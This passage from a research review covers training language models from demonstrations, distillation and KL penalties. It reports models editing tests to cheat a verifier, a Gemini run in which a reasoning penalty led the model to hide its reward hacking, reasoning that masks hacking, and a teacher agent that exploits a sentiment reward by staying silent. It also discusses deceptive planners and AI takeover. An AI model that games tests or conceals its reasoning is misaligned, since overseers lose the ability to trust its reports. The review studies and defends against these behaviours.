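Another model was trained on the discriminator's reward without the verifier. It learned how large a correction usually is but not what to correct, so it made small edits and was no more accurate than before.

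Adding the two rewards worked about as well as multiplying them on this task. The researchers suggest that resemblance rises gradually as edits get smaller, so even the sum encourages small edits. There is also little conflict here between looking like a human's correction and passing the tests.

### Stories and what the discriminator sees

No program could check success in the story task, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compare each generated story with one that a human had written for the same prompt. The generated story passed if Gemini picked it over the human one. The human stories were 25,000 popular responses to writing prompts on Reddit. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results using a different judging prompt, to reduce the risk of rewarding stories that merely suited the training judge.

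The model trained only to win these comparisons won slightly more often than VARL but wrote much less varied stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. When GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories by 15 features, including genre, pacing and amount of dialogue, VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones.

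VARL's discriminator keeps learning, so an ominous tone loses reward once the policy overuses it. SFT on the human stories, by contrast, lowered the win rate and moved the features further from those of human stories, because the model wrote incoherently and repeated itself. The researchers attribute this to compounding errors.

VARL's final win rate of 22% is still far below 50%, the rate at which its stories would match the human ones on this measure. The result also depends on language models' preferences, since they served as both judges and labellers.

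Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote a short description of each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator compared those descriptions. When the researchers gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and story lengths swung widely during training. The policy also received lower rewards from the judge.

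A clinical version of VARL would need the same care. Suppose the verifier passes any note that mentions the diagnosis later confirmed by a scan. A policy could exploit this by listing every known cause of chest pain. A discriminator given the number of diagnoses proposed in each note could detect this, because specialists don't write such lists. The feature map therefore has to include properties that reveal cheating as well as those that make a note pleasant to read.

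### A verifier the model could rewrite

The third task, Countdown-Code, tested whether demonstrations could discourage cheating directly. It is a version of the arithmetic game Countdown in which a model receives an empty solution file and a file of tests, and must return both with the tests unchanged. The flawed verifier runs the returned solution against the returned tests, so a model can pass by editing the tests. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed the returned tests but failed the original ones.

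OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained cheating. After supervised fine-tuning on them, a 3-billion-parameter model seldom cheated but solved few problems. Training on the flawed verifier's reward then taught it to stop doing the arithmetic and edit the tests instead.

Penalising departure from the SFT model did not prevent the cheating. The cheating rate stayed above 96% at penalty strengths of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the model solved almost as many problems as one trained on the original tests.

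The researchers explain that the penalty compares tokens, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one. The formula from the section on penalties suggests that the penalty was also too weak. If the SFT model cheated once in 100 attempts, always cheating would be a departure of 4.6 nats. At β = 0.01, the penalty would subtract only 0.046 from the reward, while cheating raises the pass rate from about 0.2 to 1. Cancelling that gain would need a β of about 0.17. The experiment shows that ordinary penalties failed, but not whether a much stronger one would have worked. A penalty that strong might also have stopped the model from learning arithmetic. In the story task, a β of 0.01 already limited the gain in win rate, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's.

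VARL's cheating rate rose at around step 30 and then quickly fell to nearly zero. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the policy and gave it a low score. As the product example shows, when cheating scores low, honest attempts can earn more reward on average even if they pass much less often.

Cheating fell as low as 1% when one demonstration in ten cheated, which is surprisingly far below what an ideal discriminator would have allowed. Such a discriminator would treat cheating as unusual only once the policy cheated more often than the demonstrations did. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time and cheats always pass. Cheating and honest attempts then earn the same average reward when about 14% of the policy's answers cheat. At that point a cheat earns 0.32, and an honest attempt earns 0.53 if it passes, or 0.32 on average.

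The replay buffer may explain part of the difference. It kept examples from when cheating was common, so the discriminator could continue to treat cheating as typical of the policy even after cheating became rare. A policy that hardly ever cheats also has few chances to learn that cheating increases its reward. The researchers didn't test either explanation, and VARL may not always remove a bad habit found in the demonstrations. If most of the demonstrations included cheating, the discriminator would reward it.

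The choice between adding and multiplying the two rewards mattered much more here than in bug fixing. When they were added, an answer that edited the tests kept its reward for passing even if the discriminator recognised it, whereas multiplying them cut the reward nearly to zero.

The cheating in this task was easy to recognise because the discriminator saw the edited test file. A cheat that didn't show up in the features would receive the same reward as honest work. The researchers also say that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it, and that VARL needs a fair number of demonstrations. They leave small demonstration sets and noisy verifiers to future work.

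### Why VARL's discriminator did not teach accuracy

VARL's discriminator did not improve accuracy when used without a verifier, either in bug fixing or in Countdown-Code. RARO's critic, which also learned from demonstrations, raised accuracy on its version of Countdown from 2% to 54%. The VARL paper concludes that correctness is harder to imitate than edit size, because every demonstration shows how much the expert changed but only implies that the result works. That seems right for VARL's discriminator, but RARO's results show that not all learned critics have this limit.

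The most likely reason for the difference is that RARO's critic could reason in writing before giving a verdict. VARL's discriminator is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single probability. It has to do the arithmetic internally to recognise a wrong answer in Countdown, whereas a reasoning critic can write out each step. RARO lost most of its advantage over SFT when Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning in their test on harder mathematics.

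VARL's discriminator also had easier differences to learn. In bug fixing, it received the original program and the whole correction, so it could often recognise the policy's work by the size of the edit without checking whether the program worked. Even on Countdown-Code, it received complete files with their own layout and coding style. Pausing its training at 80% accuracy could have made this worse, because training would pause even if the discriminator had reached 80% by recognising style and had learned nothing about correctness.

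RARO's critic had the further advantage of comparing the expert's answer with the policy's, while VARL's discriminator judged one answer at a time. Training length may also have mattered. At 128 questions per step, one pass through VARL's data took about 170 steps for bug fixing and 120 for Countdown-Code. A longer run might have removed the differences in style, leaving only differences in correctness for the discriminator to detect.

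No experiment separates these explanations. A good test would give VARL a critic that reasons and compares pairs of answers, while keeping the tasks and models the same. Until someone runs it, it is safest to assume that a model learns style from a discriminator like VARL's, and that any increase in competence comes from the verifier.

### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

In all three of VARL's tasks, the discriminator saw only the finished work or a description of it. In the two tasks where the model reasoned in writing first, the feature map removed the reasoning. An incident at Google shows why developers should be careful about which part of the output they reward or penalise.

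*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly, or by reward hacking without writing about it.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but hacking-associated features became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

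If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned in the reasoning rose about fourfold, from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have seen fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

This was a small run, not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model in that run kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The comparison supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the first model to stop mentioning its hacks. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

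A KL penalty may have a similar effect, since it usually applies to the reasoning as well as the answer. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to that of the original model, which hadn't learned to hack, while the reward changed the answer.

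A resemblance reward could do the same if it covered the reasoning. If a hospital rewarded a model for reasoning like a specialist, the model might learn to write that it had considered a patient's swollen calf and long flight, even when it had chosen the diagnosis some other way. If the hospital applied the resemblance reward only to the finished note, the reasoning would be more useful to a physician checking whether the model took a shortcut.

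## Testing whether the model has the expert's skill or only the manner

In 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitators. These models had up to 13 billion parameters and learned from as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

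Automatic tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving gave a very different picture. Accuracy didn't improve, and sometimes it fell. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitating ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's manner:

| Measure | Before training | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
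|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answers | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same question, so it is roughly the best an imitator could do.

Imitation could still teach a narrow skill. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling Natural Questions, it scored 27% on that benchmark. They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take far more data or a better starting model.

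### Copying written reasoning

In 2023, models trained to imitate stronger ones mostly learned from finished answers. Developers now often fine-tune a student on a stronger model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working toward an answer, and the gains can be much larger. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are numbers, so a confident tone can't raise the score. The model's score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

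To find out what students learn from such traces, the researchers trained new students on faulty versions of a dataset. Each version contained about 4,600 traces from another reasoning model. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
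| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. They use "structure" to mean steps that follow from one another, including going back after a mistake. Reasoning this way is arguably already part of the skill. The student trained on traces with two-thirds of their steps missing imitated the surface, using words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the untrained model and writing nine times as much, but it was less accurate.

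Some of the gain from imitation may come from ability the model already has. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter maths model on only ten worked solutions. Its average score on five tests rose from 37.8% to 64.0%, and it still reached 62.6% when the ten solutions ended in wrong answers. Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model probably learned how to lay out work it could already do. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 21.6% on one of the tests in one comparison and 37.5% in another, which suggests that its measured ability depended a lot on how the researchers asked the questions.

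Lippmann and Yang (2025) got a similar result in *Style over Substance* with artificial traces that copied the stylistic patterns of real ones. Student models learned about as much from the artificial traces as from the real ones, and improved even when the artificial traces led to wrong answers.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shape of Thought* that a trace with a wrong final answer can still be useful, since it often contains many valid steps. They also found that a small model learned more from another model's solutions than from human ones, scoring 23% instead of 17% on competition problems, partly because the wording was closer to its own. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports a related effect, in which answers polished by a stronger model scored higher with graders but could be worse training data for small models.

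The correctness of the traces mattered more on Countdown, which the models could hardly play before training. Chandra and colleagues' models reached 36% accuracy when trained on correct traces and 16% when trained on wrong ones. Flawed examples may be enough to bring out a skill that a model already mostly has, but learning a new one seems to require better examples.

### When the reasoning is irrelevant

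Mazes allow a stricter test because a program can check every step of the reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and a correct route. For a second data set, they swapped the search records between mazes but kept each maze's correct route.

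| Training data | Correct routes | Valid search records among the correct routes |
|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | none written |
| Routes and matching records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Routes and swapped records | 83.3% | 0% |

The swapped records contained no information about the maze being solved, but they helped as much as the real ones. One possible reason is that writing any text in a consistent format gives the model more computation before it commits to a route. Consistency seems to matter, since in a smaller experiment swapping a few of the records lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it.

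The models trained on swapped records had learned to find routes through new mazes, but their written reasoning was only imitation. Rewarding correct routes didn't fix this. In one model trained on matching records, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of correct routes with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) similarly found that in question answering, incorrect traces produced the best final answers, although correct traces produced better intermediate steps.

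The strongest evidence that content matters comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had a model write solutions to 935 maths problems under two conditions. In one, it saw only the problem; in the other, it also saw the answer and was told to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with correct answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

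The copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1% on a competition benchmark, about the same as before training. The copy trained on solutions written toward a known answer scored 78.9%, and on harder olympiad problems the gap was 27 points. Length doesn't explain the gap, because training on ordinary solutions cut to match the shorter ones still gave 95.0%. Showing the answer did little harm by itself, since the loss shrank to about one point when the instruction was neutral.

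These results are compatible with the maze experiment. A model can treat an irrelevant record as filler and learn from the correct route. A solution written backward from the answer looks relevant, but it teaches a procedure the model can't follow without the answer. The effect also depends on the task, since Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice questions.

Training a model on truncated reasoning can work less well than training it on no reasoning at all. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a model that operates websites completed 41.5% of its tasks after training on a teacher's full reasoning, 33.6% after training without the reasoning, and 26.8% after training with each passage of reasoning cut off at 250 characters.

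### Better medical answers with worse reasons

A model's answers to medical questions can improve while its stated reasons get worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's worked answers to 10,178 medical exam questions. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each new question, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%.

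They then told another language model to check each step of the reasoning and ignore its tone. It found errors in 30.6% of the student's steps before training and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. The error rate rose even on questions the student answered correctly both times, from 22.1% to 37.5%. The increase was largest in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses.

Most of the improvement came from questions where the student had been close to the right answer. In 123 of the 159 cases where its most common answer changed from wrong to right, the right option had ranked second. A small shift was enough to correct these answers, whereas writing like the teacher required the student to support many more medical claims. A model trained this way could correctly name the embolism in our patient with chest pain but rule out pneumonia for a false reason.

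About a quarter of the increase in errors came from the 4% of training answers that the teacher wrote after seeing the correct option, which fits the finding of Lee and colleagues. But errors didn't increase on a set of school science questions, and a weaker student model's medical answers and reasoning both improved.

### Traits that travel with the task data

A student can also pick up a teacher's tendencies from unrelated work. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter teacher, one to accept a risk of harm to people when pursuing a goal and one to avoid it. Both teachers then answered the same ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers trained students only on the correct answers.

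In later tests, a student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided the harmful choice 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting teacher. The two students scored 56.0% and 57.9% on new knowledge questions, so a test of skill would hardly have distinguished them.

Reading the training answers wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words, often ordinary ones. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the difference between the students from 27.7 to 19.6 percentage points and, for another student model, from 23.5 to 9.5 points.

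The tendency also passed to students through on-policy distillation, where the teacher only scored text the students wrote. The effect was weaker with a different family of teachers, and it didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests. Tang and Yen trained these tendencies into the teachers deliberately, so an ordinary teacher may have less to pass on. Still, anyone who distils from a teacher should test the student's choices as well as its knowledge.

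### Test 1: Score outcomes without the style

The five tests below use cases kept out of training and compare the model before and after training. They begin with the most direct measure of skill and end with the one that takes the most expert time.

The grader in this test should see only what decides success. For clinical notes, that means checking only the diagnosis against the later scan.

The developer should also test a control model trained on about ten well-laid-out examples. Yang and colleagues found that so few examples can produce a large gain, so any improvement beyond the control's is better evidence of new skill.

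The result is bad if the model's output becomes more like specialists' notes but the model doesn't make more correct diagnoses. Something similar happened with the models trained to imitate ChatGPT. If the control does as well as the fully trained model, the fully trained model probably learned little from the rest of the demonstrations.

### Test 2: Change the surface and keep the substance

Evaluators can check the grader by rewriting the model's outputs in another style, without correcting their mistakes, and grading them again. If the score changes much, the grader is responding to style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of language models as graders, provides instructions for such rewrites, such as making an answer as concise as possible.

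Style affected some of the grading in Jiang and colleagues' study. One grader measured a 14.3-point increase in errors when it wasn't told to ignore style, and a 7.7-point increase when it was. The main grader still found an 18.6-point increase after the researchers rewrote the text to swap the two models' tones, so style doesn't explain the whole effect.

One way to check the model is to rewrite the patient's history in different words, which should not change the diagnosis. Another is to change a finding that matters, such as the swollen calf, while keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. This should often change the diagnosis.

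A model can pass the rewording test and still fail when the evidence changes. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) examined models that answer questions from a document. On-policy distillation made them more accurate, and most of the gain remained after paraphrasing. But when the researchers changed the document to support a different answer, the models could keep giving the old one.

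Suppose a model diagnoses an embolism in 80 of 100 patients who had one. If it still diagnoses one in 75 of them after someone deletes the swollen calf, the long flight and the sharp pain from their histories, it isn't using that evidence. The same method can detect causal confusion, for instance by deleting the physician's request for a scan.

### Test 3: Go beyond the demonstrated cases

New cases should include some harder than the demonstrations and some different in kind, such as rare conditions or patients from another hospital. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes that took A* between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens to search. The model solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those that took up to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those that took up to 4,500. A* follows the same rules on all of these mazes, so the model had not fully learned the algorithm it was copying.

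Easy cases can hide a serious loss of skill. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two sets of solutions produced equal scores on the easiest competition problems but differed by about 20 points on the hardest levels.

A sharp drop in the model's accuracy just outside the range of the demonstrations is a bad sign. Specialists also do worse on hard cases, so they should attempt the same ones for comparison. If their accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the model's falls from 85% to 50%, difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's decline.

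### Test 4: Track length and variety

The length of a model's output is easy to measure, and it should be compared with both the length of the expert's and the difficulty of the case. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, measured how closely the length of a model's reasoning followed the time that people needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. For its students, it fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 afterwards, so they had learned to write at length without learning which problems called for it.

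Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, so a poor match between length and difficulty is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a model lacks skill.

Other warning signs are easier to interpret. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they reach the length limit without answering. In the maths experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on backward-written solutions failed to finish 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. Answers that grow much longer than the demonstrations, as PARED's did with a frozen discriminator, also suggest a shortcut.

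One way to test for variety is to have the model write 16 notes per patient and count the different diagnoses. If specialists would disagree about a patient but the model always gives the same diagnosis, training has probably removed useful alternatives.

Expressions of doubt are also worth counting. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a student model that wrote almost as much as its teacher but expressed uncertainty about half as often. A normal amount of doubt does not guarantee skill, though. The model that Jiang and colleagues trained hedged about as often as before, although it made many more errors.

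### Test 5: Have experts judge blind

The crowd workers who rated the models that imitated ChatGPT also judged blind, but they lacked the knowledge or time to notice confident mistakes. So the judges need to be experts in the subject, with enough time to check individual claims.

Jiang and colleagues gave two clinicians 450 reasoning steps, 150 each from the original model, the trained model and the teacher, without revealing which model had written each one. Both clinicians found an error rate about 13 percentage points higher in the trained model's steps than in the original's, with a standard error of roughly five points. The clinicians gave different labels to 18% of the steps.

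A hospital could mix notes written by its own specialists with notes written by the model before and after training, all in the same layout. Reviewers should mark each medical claim before giving an overall rating, since style can more easily influence an overall impression. It would be a bad sign if non-experts preferred the trained model's notes but the specialists saw no improvement, and worse if the specialists found more errors than before.

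### The share of the skill gap closed

The raw scores from these tests are hard to compare, because a gain of ten points may be most of what was possible or very little of it. A more useful figure is

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (ceiling − score before).

The ceiling can be the expert's score, or the score of the same model trained with a reliable verifier. A share of 100% means training reached the ceiling, and a negative share means training made the model worse.

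In the 7-billion-parameter maths results of Cai and colleagues, RARO closed (57.5 − 44.2)/(66.2 − 44.2), or about 60%, of the gap between the baseline and the verifier-trained model. The figure for SFT was −9%. If each score has a standard error of about two points, the 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the SFT figure is indistinguishable from zero.

The formula also works for measures of style and for error rates, where the ceiling is lower than the starting value.

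| Training and measure | Before | After | Ceiling | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARO: maths problems | 44.2% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |
| SFT: the same problems | 44.2% | 42.3% | 66.2% | −9% |
| Imitating ChatGPT broadly: factual questions | 20% | 15% | 31% | −45% |
| Imitating ChatGPT on similar questions: factual questions | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |
| Imitating ChatGPT broadly: using lists when it does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
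| Medical distillation: answers to hard cases | 53.4% | 57.4% | 76.5% | 17% |
| Medical distillation: passages of reasoning with errors | 65.5% | 78.4% | 44.3% | −61% |

Broad imitation of ChatGPT nearly closed the gap in the use of lists but widened the gap in factual knowledge. The medical figures come from a further test by Jiang and colleagues on difficult clinical cases. In that test, the answers came slightly closer to the teacher's standard, but the reasoning moved further from it.

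The share depends heavily on the choice of ceiling. If the ceiling is a verifier-trained model, it represents what the same model could learn from a reliable reward, which may be far below a specialist's skill. The share also becomes unreliable when the ceiling is close to the starting score. If the gap is two points, a one-point error changes the share by 50 percentage points.

### Graders that cannot judge substance

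Experts are expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge quality. The model may have the same weaknesses as a non-expert human grader. In the tests of the ChatGPT imitators, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

Research proposals are especially hard to grade because nobody has yet done the work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance.

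Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance could be bad luck, or the model could tend to choose something the experts dislike.

Training against such a grader would be risky. Suppose it gives 1 to the proposal it prefers and 0 to the other. At 60% agreement, the better proposal scores only 0.2 higher on average than the worse one, and at 50% their average scores are equal. A change in wording that sways the grader more strongly could easily raise the reward more than a better idea would.

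Finished work gives the judge much more evidence. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

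These scores still depend on judgement, and they don't show which kind of training produced the improvement. But an evaluator can open the finished files and check whether they meet the client's request, whereas someone judging a proposal has to predict how the work would turn out.

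## Whether closeness to an expert restrains a strong optimiser

Tests can only catch failures in cases evaluators think to try. Some researchers hope that keeping a model's behaviour close to that of human experts will prevent harm in untested cases, even if the model becomes very good at maximising reward. The strongest argument for this hope applies to models that only imitate experts.

### The case for pure imitators

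Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider the most extreme harm, an AI system that takes control of humanity and then causes or allows human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it probably wouldn't behave this way.

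The argument covers only harms that people don't cause. A perfect imitator of physicians would still miss some blood clots, as physicians do. The argument is also less convincing for a system with powers that no human has had, because there is no record of what people would do with them.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, objects that because people make decisions partly by planning, a flexible model that imitates their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a human may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without a limit. Such a planner might seek money or freedom from interference, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger is unsure how serious the problem is, and notes that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

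Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this objection, which is that a model will learn to "achieve the goal as well as possible" because that rule is simpler than "achieve the goal as a human would". They reply that the model has to fit all its training data, and that a model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and perfect planning in a few would need extra rules for the exceptions. The data also contain no perfect planning of the dangerous kind. For example, someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but doesn't take over the world to make sure the paper turns out well.

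This reply works best when the demonstrations show where human planning stops. If every recorded task ends within a week, a planner that looks a month ahead and one with no limit may predict the same actions, so we couldn't tell from the data which is right. The causal confusion experiments described earlier also produced models that predicted demonstrations well but followed the wrong rule. Those models became less competent, though, and didn't turn into more ambitious planners.

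Another objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is that a network might contain a planner with its own goals. The planner would imitate people during training so that training left it unchanged, and pursue its goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter give two replies:

- An imitator's training rewards only the current prediction, so such a planner has little reason to model a world that continues after it.
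- The network would also need a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner could only approve that part's answer. A fixed "yes" would do the same job, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use.

They don't consider the second reply conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network.

They also limit their conclusion to imitators. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, and suggest that regulators treat the two differently. A model trained with SFT on specialists' notes is an imitator. If the developer then trains it on a verifier's reward, the argument no longer applies, even if a KL penalty keeps it near the SFT model. A policy rewarded by a discriminator is a borderline case. The developer wants it to be indistinguishable from the expert, but it learns whatever the discriminator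 rewards, which in PARED's frozen run was length.

### Close to the imitator but far from the expert

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a reward-seeking policy has to stay near an imitator. The imitator serves as the reference policy because the human experts' own probabilities are unknown.

SFT makes KL(expert ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ imitator) small. It is tempting to conclude that KL(policy ‖ expert) is small too, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that the experts never take a certain harmful action, while the imitator and the policy each take it once in 1,000 cases. Then

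KL(expert ‖ imitator) = ln(1/0.999) = 0.001 nats

KL(policy ‖ imitator) = 0

KL(policy ‖ expert) = infinity.

More demonstrations would reduce the imitator's error only slowly. An action that the expert takes once in 1,000 times has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 demonstrations, so a careful imitator that hasn't seen it can't rule it out. If the imitator gives the action a probability of one in 1,000, a policy that always takes it is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

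### The theorem on new situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start with more weight, and programs that predict the data badly lose weight.

The theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. Its proof works roughly as follows:

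1. Take any program that has predicted the human's actions so far.
2. Write a twin that behaves identically until a certain event occurs for the first time. After that, the twin chooses actions that earn close to the maximum reward.
3. The twin needs only L extra bits, to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2⁻ᴸ times the original's.
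4. Before the event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event occurs, the imitator must give the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ. A policy that switches to it incurs a KL divergence of at most L × ln 2 nats in total, however long it continues.

If L is 30, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a billion, so making the switch adds about 21 nats to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. The humans in the data might never behave this way, but the data don't show what they would do after the event.

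More data helps very little. As the record grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so the simplest of them takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

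The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists near the imitator, but not that training will find it. That policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, for example if the surest way to earn reward is to take control of the system that assigns it. Also, nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a neural network may not represent as many strange possibilities.

Total variation distance, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities directly, works worse than KL divergence as a constraint. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted human. Under a limit on KL divergence, any action that is impossible under the reference at least stays impossible.

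### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To look for the same effect in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model, played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment model rated the reply. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

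The researchers first tried an ordinary fixed KL penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. A penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, or 0.5 each. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes eight, the conversation has room for six ordinary replies, worth at most 6 points in total, or 32 silent ones, worth 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it could not make every reply empty, but it used almost all of its budget moving towards that behaviour.

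Most of the penalty came in the first few replies. After several silences, the reference model assigns high probability to more silence, so staying silent adds almost no penalty. In on-policy distillation, repetition similarly lowered the divergence from the teacher.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
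| Reference model and 10-nat agent | Reference, 85% | Reference, 71% |
| Reference model and 20-nat agent | Reference, 89% | Reference, 96% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but a teacher who ignores the student is obviously unhelpful, so the result hardly depends on how good the judge is.

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to the student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model that imitates them, though they couldn't measure this directly.

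Lengthening the conversation without changing the total budget left silence about as common with 10 nats and made it more common with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. It also lowered the average divergence per token, so a lower average does not necessarily mean a stricter limit. This is another reason to watch the total divergence as well as the average.

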